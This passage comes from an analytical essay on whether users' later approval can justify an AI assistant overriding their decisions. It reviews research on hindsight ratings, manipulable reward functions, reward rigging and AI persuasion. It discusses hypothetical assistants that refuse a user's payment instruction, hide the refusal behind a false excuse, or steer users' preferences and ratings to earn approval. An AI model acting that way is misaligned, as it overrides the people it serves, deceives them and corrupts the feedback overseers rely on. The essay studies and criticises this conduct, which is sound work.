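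They then recruited 200 people online and assigned half of them to each kind of chatbot. The participants chose from a few fixed questions, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
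|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would think the chatbots were about equally good. The later ratings show which one misled people, so asking people later is clearly better here.

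It is less clear how far this extends beyond the shop. The participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers had told them what to want. Those who bought nothing got no further information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a good television would have had no reason to lower his rating. A person may likewise not know that an override has deprived them of a good result.

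Outcome bias, which makes people blame a doctor for bad luck, probably matters less in training an AI system than in judging a single decision. Training draws on thousands of ratings, so luck largely averages out, and advice that usually works will score better than advice that usually fails.

Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why hindsight helps. An immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen after the conversation, so the chatbot can raise the rating by raising those expectations. Their method simulates the outcome without the conversation, so a rosy description can't improve it. They argue that this works even when the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. But their theory treats what the person wants as fixed. The shopper needs 8K resolution both before and after the conversation. If a chatbot could persuade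 him that he had never needed it, he might be happy with the wrong television, and a later rating would reward the persuasion.

### When the system can change the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows from dropping the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed. In one example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request is a small-scale self-binding directive, and it raises the same question of whether to follow a person's earlier or later instruction.

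In another version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She ends up eating badly and truly content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

The usual mathematical model for training such systems contains a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same step can therefore have several scores, depending on which state's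 reward function is used. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but would score it at +100 once he became a conspiracy theorist. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals over three steps are as follows.

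| Who does the scoring | Showing him conspiracy theories three times | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

We can't tell from the scores alone which version of the person should judge. Most people will think that the first row gives the right answer, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, such as a system that gives piano lessons to a girl who hates them at first and comes to love them. In that case, many people would prefer the last row.

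### An example with approval rates

Later approval can reward the wrong behaviour even when a system changes people less thoroughly than Bob was changed. Suppose a company offers an assistant that manages people's money, and trains it on whether they approve of its conduct a month later. Users ask it to book holidays. One version books good holidays at fair prices. A month later, 80 percent of its users approve, and the others had bad weather or regret the expense.

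Another version refuses, moves the money into savings, and sends the user messages all month about how sensible this was. Without the messages, 50 percent of users would have approved by then. The messages bring round nine in ten of the rest, so approval reaches

0.50 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.95.

Training on later approval favours the version that refuses. It would still beat 0.80 if its messages worked less well than this, as long as they persuaded more than six in ten. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher. If some early versions happened to send such messages, later ones would send more.

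Counting the users' earlier opinions would help. Suppose that, at the time of the request, 90 percent would approve of booking the holiday and 5 percent of refusing. If the company gives earlier opinions a weight of *w* and later ones 1 − *w*, booking scores 0.80 + 0.10*w* and refusing scores 0.95 − 0.90*w*, so booking scores higher whenever *w* is more than 0.15. Even if the messages persuaded every user, booking would score higher at any weight above about 0.19. A fairly small weight on what people wanted beforehand therefore protects them in this case, though the company would have to defend its choice of weight, as the government did with Nina and her year of service.

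### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give a system when people can change, and find fault with all of them.

| Objective | Who scores the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Changing her early can pay off later |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
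| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | She can't benefit from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her to improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave her development as it would have been | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Harm that appears later doesn't count |
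| Privileged reward | Whichever version someone has decided is the right one | Somebody has to decide |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward is the closest to "you'll thank me later". The argument for it is that people's views generally improve with time, which is often true. But Carroll and colleagues think it gives a system something like "carte blanche" to influence people, even more than real-time reward does. In Bob's case, final reward favours influence immediately, while real-time reward favours it only from the third step. The researchers also suggest that ordinary training on ratings already resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Without precautions, such training may favour flattering people, sounding authoritative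 or hiding information.

Scoring an AI system's actions by what the person wanted at the start isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that scores its actions by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he comes to hate the life. It would change Derek even though it aimed at his original wishes.

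The researchers also found that looking further ahead can help or harm. Clickbait pleases people today but makes them trust a website less next month, so a system that counted only today's clicks would keep supplying it. A system that looked further ahead would also count the lost trust. But influence whose benefits take time to appear, like Bob's conversion, becomes worthwhile to the system only over a longer period. The researchers proved that, under certain simplifying conditions, real-time scoring will always favour changing a person if the period is long enough and the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one could be.

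Training AI systems on people's later judgments avoids rewarding advice that people come to regret, but it can reward the systems for changing people so that they don't regret it.

These are toy examples, and they show only that such failures are possible. Carroll and colleagues also assume that developers know exactly how each version of a person would score everything, which developers never know in practice. A simplification that matters more for paternalism is that Bob, in the model, can score being shown conspiracy theories but can't directly score being turned into somebody who likes them. People do have opinions about how others may change them. Someone might welcome new views she reached by reading and resent the same views if she got them from a month of flattering messages. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that letting reward functions score the changes themselves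 might help distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

Some years earlier, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a system that must learn what its goal should be while it is already acting, and asked what would stop it from influencing what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points if the child should be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if the child should be a doctor, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals that answer. The researchers call such a learning process uninfluenceable, because the right goal depends on facts that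 the learner can't change. But if the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

They call a learning process unriggable if the learner's actions don't change, on average, which goal it ends up with. This weaker requirement isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays White or Black at chess, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it earns the point if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by pressing the switch and losing on purpose, because losing at chess is easy.

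A system that can rig its goal may even accept a loss under every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available from asking the father. In the researchers' simulation of the same family, a program moved around a small grid where it could collect money, pick up a stethoscope or visit either parent. When both parents would have said doctor, the program learned to avoid them. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the money. Its expected score was 4.9 points by its own scoring, but −0.1 by the parents' actual opinion.

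If a company trains an assistant on users' later approval and counts silence as neutral, the assistant could score best by asking for opinions only from users who are likely to be pleased.

Armstrong and colleagues explain their proposed remedy with an envelope. A system told to pursue the goal written in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will say in an hour, the system can write its own. But if the goal is what the envelope would have said in an hour had nobody switched the system on, the system gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

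Approval a month from now is like the envelope that nobody has written yet. In the holiday example, the corresponding remedy would be to score the refusal by what users would have thought of it if the assistant had sent no messages. The refusal then scores 0.50 instead of 0.95, and booking the holiday scores higher. The company could estimate this score by refusing some users and sending them no messages, but it would wrong those users by doing so.

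The remedy has two weaknesses here. Some of the 50 percent might have approved only because the refusal was final and they had come to accept it, so leaving out the messages doesn't leave out all of the influence. The remedy would also ignore good influence. If the assistant had refused because the holiday company was a fraud, and had shown the user the evidence, the approval it earned by explaining would not count. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, but later approval was attractive because nobody had to decide in advance what was good for the person.

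### How users rate real conversations

The evidence from assistants in everyday use is thinner, and it is more about assistants influencing users than overriding their choices. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs or with value judgments that weren't their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Anthropic's assistant Claude rated about 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that kept them private. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming that a user was the target of an organized plot, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions.

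Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true whether the potential disempowerment concerned the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The researchers picked out conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users had, for instance, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, the conversations got a much smaller share of thumbs up than average. The same was true where users seemed to have adopted value judgments that weren't their own. But users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it, in some cases by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators, still gave more thumbs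 up than average.

The results fit both arguments about asking later. Like the shoppers who learned about their televisions, users whose plans went wrong gave lower ratings. Users whose beliefs had changed, like Bob, did not. But the study can't confirm the arguments, because it compares different conversations and doesn't follow the same user from one rating to the next. Nobody knows whether the users who regretted sending a message would have given a thumbs up the day before.

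The method also partly determines the result. To find users who had acted against their values, the researchers looked for remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" and "you made me do stupid things". People who write that will give poor ratings, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. To find users who had adopted a false belief, they looked for remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is already a kind of thanks. A user who followed the advice, came to regret it and never returned would appear in neither group.

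There are other reasons for caution. Few users rate their conversations, and Anthropic notes that those who do may be reacting to unusually good or bad ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which answer the user liked, or whether the user would have preferred a more cautious one. Claude rated severity, and over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. These users had also mostly asked for what they got. Anthropic describes them as handing over their judgment voluntarily, so their approval is weak evidence of how people would rate an assistant that had refused them.

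Even if users prefer such conversations, training needn't make an assistant produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a preference model of the kind that Anthropic trains to be helpful, honest and harmless. Letting the model choose from more answers didn't much change how often it picked a disempowering one. So it didn't strongly reward such answers, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either.

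Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction, and having them check in with users from time to time. This would probably help the user who sent the wrong message to his girlfriend, since a week later he could say he wished he had written it himself. But a user who has cut off his family because of an imaginary plot would probably tell the assistant a week later that it had been right.

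## Whether later approval can validate an AI system's override

An AI assistant with access to its user's email and bank account can override the user's decisions as well as influence them. If the user later says the assistant did the right thing, its developer may be tempted to treat this approval as permission.

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to send £30,000, most of her savings, to her friend Colin, who is opening a bakery. She has read his business plan, knows that many new food businesses close, and wants to help him anyway. Then she leaves for a week of walking in the mountains, where her phone won't work. Colin needs the money by Friday. The assistant concludes that she can't afford the risk, doesn't send the money, and sends her a message explaining why, which she reads on Sunday. Colin borrows money elsewhere and opens in a smaller shop. By December the bakery has closed, and Ruth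 thanks the assistant.

An AI system overrides its user when, for the user's own good, it declines, delays, alters or replaces something the user has decided about their own affairs. Ruth's assistant declined. It could also have waited until after Colin's deadline, sent him £3,000, or bought government bonds with the money. How much an override interferes depends on what else the user can do. If Ruth had been at home, she could have read the message and paid Colin through her bank's website in two minutes, and the assistant would have been more like a friend who won't post a letter for her. But she was in the mountains and had no other way to pay him.

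Some similar actions would not be paternalistic. If the assistant had held the money because it had evidence that Colin was laundering it for a gang, it would have been protecting other people, and Ruth's thanks would hardly matter. If it had spent her savings on computing power to finish some other task, it would have exceeded its authority, but not for her own good. If it had paused only to ask whether she had typed an extra zero, it would have resembled the soft paternalist at Mill's bridge.

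### Ruth's thanks as a justification

Someone who thinks that Ruth's thanks made the override permissible has to defend four claims:

1. Her approval is informed.
2. She approves of the decision to hold the money, and isn't only glad that she still has it.
3. Neither the override nor the assistant's account of it produced her approval.
4. Approval in December can make it permissible for the assistant to have held the money in March.

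Ruth knows that the bakery closed. She may not know that the assistant applies the same rule to every user who sends a friend more than half of their savings, or how many of those friends did well. A company must know the material facts when it ratifies a contract. By that standard, Ruth's thanks count for little until she learns these facts, which she could do from a good record. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to document what they have done when they take irreversible actions, and to explain how someone could reverse it.

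But the assistant that held the money would also write the record. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motives and acts on them, warns that AI systems often phrase their output authoritatively, which masks the subjective judgments in it. If the assistant reports that the bakery was "unsuitable" for Ruth, it presents its opinion that her savings should matter more to her than helping Colin as if it were a fact.

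The easiest way to test the claim that Ruth approves of the decision is to change the ending. Suppose the bakery thrives. The person who lent Colin the money gets a share of the profits, Colin remembers that Ruth let him down, and Ruth is furious. The assistant knew the same things in March in both versions. If her thanks would have made the override permissible and her fury would make it wrong, then whether it was permissible depends on how well the bakery did.

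Suppose that nine in ten users thank the assistant when the venture fails, and one in ten when it succeeds. If 60 percent of the ventures fail, the share of users who approve is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

If 90 percent fail, the approval rate is 82 percent. The assistant could therefore earn a high approval rate just by intervening where failure is likely. But Ruth already knew that failure was likely. She objected, or would have if asked, to the assistant deciding that the risk was too great for her, and a high failure rate doesn't show that it was entitled to decide that.

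The override may also have produced Ruth's approval. Colin opened in a smaller shop on borrowed money, and the bakery might have survived with her £30,000. If so, the assistant helped cause the closure that made her grateful to it. She is unlikely to consider this, because the closure looks like proof that she would have lost everything. She also can't go back to March and invest, so she may have come to like the outcome because it was final, as the Harvard students did with their photographs. The assistant's explanation may have influenced her too, since she was reading it when she first thought about what had happened.

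### How persuasive the assistant's account might be

Some human interveners are good at explaining themselves, but there is now evidence that AI systems are better at it than almost anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured how much further people moved towards the persuader's side than others who had only chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

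| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Further points the AI systems moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

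In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

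These experiments didn't test whether people can be talked into approving of something an AI system has done to them. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the systems to persuade, and the topics were public policies about which many people have no firm views. Ruth knows her savings and her friend much better than she knows a proposal about planning law. On the other hand, an assistant she used every day was telling her about a loss she had escaped, whereas the people in the experiments were talking to unfamiliar systems.

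Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

Ruth's opinion could therefore depend heavily on when somebody asks for it. Suppose that, without the assistant's account, she would rate its decision at 45 out of 100. If the account moved her as far as the AI systems moved people in the experiments, she would rate it at about 58 straight after reading it and about 47 most of a year later. A developer that counted any rating above 50 as approval would record approval if it asked at once and disapproval if it waited that long. But unlike most people in the experiments, Ruth will keep talking to the system that influenced her. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open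 whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which something like this may have happened. In one group, Claude judged people's personal choices, including their spending, careers and dating, over ten to more than 200 exchanges. People asked whether what they were doing was all right, and Claude told them what they should and must do. Many adopted its language and took the commitments it prescribed as their own standards, apparently without reasoning about them independently. A user who had learned from an assistant what counts as reckless spending would be badly placed to judge whether it was right to stop her from spending recklessly.

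### One system acting, explaining and asking

Gardner and colleagues could interview patients without working for the ward that had held them. If Ruth's assistant asks "Was this helpful?" below its explanation, the same system has held the money, described the episode, and chosen when and how to ask about it. Its developer may then train the next version on her answer. A doctor can also override a patient, describe what happened, and choose when and how to ask about it, but he can't first refine his explanation on a million other patients.

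Scale also makes it certain that some overrides will fail the test. A doctor who holds one woman can hope that she will later approve. But if a developer's assistant holds back 10,000 transfers, and the developer correctly expects 80 percent of users to approve, it knows in advance that about 2,000 will not. It therefore can't claim that it reasonably expected every user's approval. If later approval makes an override permissible, the developer is choosing a policy that it knows will wrong about 2,000 people.

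Scale could give developers much better evidence than hospitals have. The psychiatric studies lacked a comparison with similar people whom nobody had overridden. An assistant that intervenes when its estimate of the risk passes some threshold will let through many transfers just below it. A year later, the developer could ask people just above and just below the threshold whether the assistant had acted rightly, and nobody would lose anything by being in the comparison.

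The developer could also measure how much the assistant's explanation affects approval. Suppose half of the overridden users get only a record of what happened and when, and the other half also get that explanation. If 55 percent of the first group approve and 80 percent of the second do, the explanation raised approval by 25 points. Some of that increase may come from honest information, so the developer would still have to find out what the explanation taught people. But it would know how much of the approval to be careful about. An outside body would have to run or at least check the comparison, since the developer would benefit from a high approval rate.

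### If the delay was hidden

Suppose instead the assistant tells Ruth that the bank's security checks delayed the payment. In December she says she was lucky the bank was so slow. Like the patient with the drug in his yoghurt, she is sincerely glad but has said nothing about the override.

The assistant might confess in December, once the bakery has closed. That would be better than never telling Ruth, but it would have picked the moment when she was most likely to forgive it, and if the bakery had done well, the assistant might have kept quiet. An assistant that confesses only when its overrides turn out well will get a lot of approval and few complaints. Even if it always confessed, Ruth would have lost the chance to object in March, when she could still have asked Colin for another week.

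Hiding the delay is a separate wrong, because the assistant lied to her. She may forgive the lie along with the override, or she may thank the assistant for the £30,000 but never trust it with a payment again.

### Approval in December for a decision in March

Suppose that Ruth's approval meets every other condition. She has read the full record, she would approve even if the bakery had succeeded, and she reached her opinion before seeing any explanation. Her approval is then good evidence that the assistant judged her situation well. But in March the assistant had her instruction to pay Colin, and the difficulties with Chwang's defence of later consent apply here too. Her approval in December can release the assistant's developer from a complaint, but it can't change the instruction the assistant had in March.

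A user who keeps the assistant after finding out what it does has arguably accepted how it will handle future transfers. If Ruth says, "Do that again if I'm ever so foolish", she has given an instruction that the assistant can follow. Her thanks then count as permission only for future transfers.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Neither of AI developers' two best-known documents on how their assistants should behave would have let Ruth's assistant hold the money on its own judgment.

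The *Model Spec* that OpenAI published in October 2025 requires an assistant acting on a user's behalf to stay within an agreed scope, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Even if the assistant thinks the user would benefit from a wider scope, it has to ask for one. It may politely object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. Where the user may have made a mistake, it should ask before taking a costly step. The scope rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch it off. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 and describe no change to this rule, though they also mention small, unspecified edits.

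The rule is strict about assistants that do too much but less clear about those that do too little. OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two of the highest-level principles conflict. That is usually the cautious choice, because an unsent email can still go out tomorrow, but in Ruth's case the assistant's override consisted of doing nothing.

Companies that build products on the models can also give them instructions that take precedence over the user's. A bank could tell its assistant to hold every large payment to a private individual for three days. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant would then probably be right to hold Ruth's money, and she would have to complain to the bank about the paternalism.

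Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It asks Claude to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the decision of the person it works for. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour their autonomy. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, which OpenAI's rule about scope does not. Sending away most of one's savings could arguably be such an exception, though the danger to Ruth is financial and she could recover from it.

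The constitution also uses a standard close to later approval, under which a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and simply giving it to them is fine unless they have said they want to become a better programmer.

This standard concerns what a person would think if they considered the matter properly, so it doesn't depend on their later thanks, and a month of flattering messages can't satisfy it. It also restrains the assistant, which may not make people dependent on it in ways they would reject. But it could be stretched to justify overriding people. An assistant might refuse to write a student's covering letter on the grounds that, on reflection, he would prefer to learn how. The safeguard in Anthropic's example is that the evidence comes from what the person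 has said they want. An assistant that guessed at the student's deeper wishes instead would be betting on an adult's later approval, as Dworkin says parents do with children.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that such rules should be published because people need to understand how and why AI systems treat them as they do, so that they can question that treatment. Ruth could use the published rules to complain about what her assistant did in March, whatever she thought of the result.

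### Overriding when approval is predictable

Some people will think these rules are too cautious. An assistant that has read years of Ruth's messages may know that she worries about money, that she has regretted two earlier loans to friends, and that people in her position nearly always wish they had kept their savings. A doctor on a night shift knows less than that about his patients. If the assistant's predictions have been accurate over thousands of cases, it seems almost perverse to let her ruin herself out of respect for a decision she will soon reject.

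This argument is strongest when the change of mind would happen anyway, as in Davies's example of the young woman who won't save for old age. If Ruth is bound to care more about security at seventy, the assistant isn't creating the opinion it appeals to.

The best reply is that the assistant could have told her its prediction, which it had within seconds of her request, before she left for the mountains. It could have written that nine in ten people who lent this much to a friend regretted it, and reminded her of the two earlier loans. If she then changed her mind, no override would be necessary. If she read it and still wanted to send the money, that would show either that the prediction left something out, such as how much she valued Colin's friendship, or that she would rather make her own mistake. Neither response would show that the assistant may decide for her.

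An accurate record doesn't answer this reply, because if an assistant explains its overrides persuasively, its predictions of approval will come true. Appealing to the user's future opinion also hides some of the developer's decisions. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI systems designed to help people flourish, raises the question of who has the standing to define flourishing, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. The developer decides whether to predict Ruth's opinion after a week or after ten years, and how confident the assistant must be before it acts, even though relying on predicted approval seems to let Ruth define flourishing for herself.

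### Never overriding a competent adult

The opposite view is that an AI system may advise a competent adult freely but must not override her. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) takes this view as part of an unusual proposal to give AI systems an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology. Under the proposal, an AI system shouldn't override a competent person's informed refusal of help, even if the help would save their life. The system may still protect people from others. When nobody can know what someone would choose, because they are unconscious or too young, it acts on values oriented towards their capacity to choose.

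Groll's argument about Fatima's car keys supports this view, as does a practical difference between doctors and AI assistants. A mistaken doctor harms one patient at a time, but an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of prudence could block the same kind of choice for millions of people. Those people might gradually stop lending money to their friends, even though no one decided they should.

The rule is hard to apply because it protects only competent and informed choices. Suppose Colin doesn't exist, and a swindler has spent three months winning Ruth's trust and warned her that her bank will try to stop the payment. She will insist that she knows what she is doing, just as she did in the original story. Someone sending away their savings at four in the morning during a manic episode may also sound lucid in a short message. The assistant can't examine the person and may see only the text.

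A defender can reply that these aren't exceptions, since neither person has made an informed and competent choice. That is true, but it moves the dispute to who counts as competent, and whoever sets the threshold could allow the same overrides by setting it too high. If preferring a friend's bakery to a savings account is evidence of impairment, the rule protects nobody who disagrees with the assistant. The rule therefore needs a test of competence that doesn't refer to what the person has chosen. The Maudsley researchers faced the same difficulty when they tested patients who denied their diagnoses.

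### Overriding only with advance authorization

Ruth could have told the assistant in January to hold any payment over £5,000 to a friend for a week, even if she insisted on sending it. Holding the money in March would then have followed her own instruction, much as a self-binding directive allows a hospital to admit someone. An assistant suits such arrangements better than a hospital does because it can apply an exact amount and period, needn't call a judge, and can remind her every few months that the rule exists. OpenAI's idea of an agreed scope, with spending limits and points at which the assistant must ask, already includes most of what such a rule needs.

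The difficulty is again what to do when she insists. Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person. That is usually sensible, since people change their minds and don't want old preferences held against them. But it means that Ruth can't easily commit herself in advance, because the assistant would treat her request to be released as her latest instruction. A developer could make an exception for instructions that say how to treat later ones. It would then have to decide what happens if, in March, Ruth has a good reason to change her mind that she didn't foresee in January.

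In March Ruth is competent, so a rule that she can't escape would let her January self overrule her. A compromise is to let her cancel the rule at any time, with the cancellation taking effect two days later. She keeps the final say, and a swindler on the telephone can't talk her out of the rule in an afternoon. She would still have missed Colin's deadline if she had cancelled too late, but she would have accepted that risk herself.

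Advance authorization doesn't protect people who never give it, and those who most need protection from themselves may be the least likely to do so. A company could enrol them automatically or ask them to tick a box when they install the assistant. But OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation teach people to approve everything, and ticking a box without reading it is a poor form of consent. If Ruth had ticked it without noticing, that would justify the assistant's override little better than her later thanks.

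### Delaying or warning instead

Many people will prefer an assistant that slows Ruth down or argues with her and then does as she says. A warning isn't an override, because it leaves the decision to her. A short delay is a mild override. It can be enough to stop a swindler who depends on hurry, and if the assistant is wrong, she loses a day.

She may also lose much more than a day. In the original story, the assistant could have called its action a delay, since it was willing to discuss the payment on Sunday, but Colin needed the money on Friday. Delaying a payment until after it is needed is the same as refusing it, so an assistant would have to know about the deadline before it could call its delay mild. The delay would also need a fixed limit, or the assistant could keep postponing the payment for as long as it disapproved.

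Warnings can also undermine autonomy, though less obviously. If an AI system can persuade almost half of the people who initially oppose a policy, an assistant that is forbidden to block Ruth's payment might still talk her out of it by making thirty claims in a few minutes, some of them false. She would cancel the payment herself and might later thank the assistant. Although nobody would have overridden her, the assistant would hardly have respected her autonomy.

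The experiments suggest one remedy. AI systems limited to about 50 words at a time, at human speed, lost their advantage over the coached debaters. They were still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so this limit alone wouldn't make the contest equal. But an assistant could also give Ruth two or three accurate facts once, and say more only if she asked.

The assistant could also help Ruth think instead of arguing for a conclusion. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends replacing "choice architectures", which steer people, with systems that leave people to form their own judgments. Ruth's assistant might ask what she would live on if the bakery closed, and whether Colin knows that the money is most of what she has. It might also propose something she can change, as *Behavior Latticing* suggests for the system it describes. It could suggest sending £10,000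 now and the rest once the shop has opened, and she could accept the amounts, change them or tell it to send everything.

If she sent £10,000 and lost it, she might be grateful in December for the £20,000 she kept. She would be thanking the assistant for its advice, and it wouldn't need her thanks to justify anything, because she made the decision herself in March.
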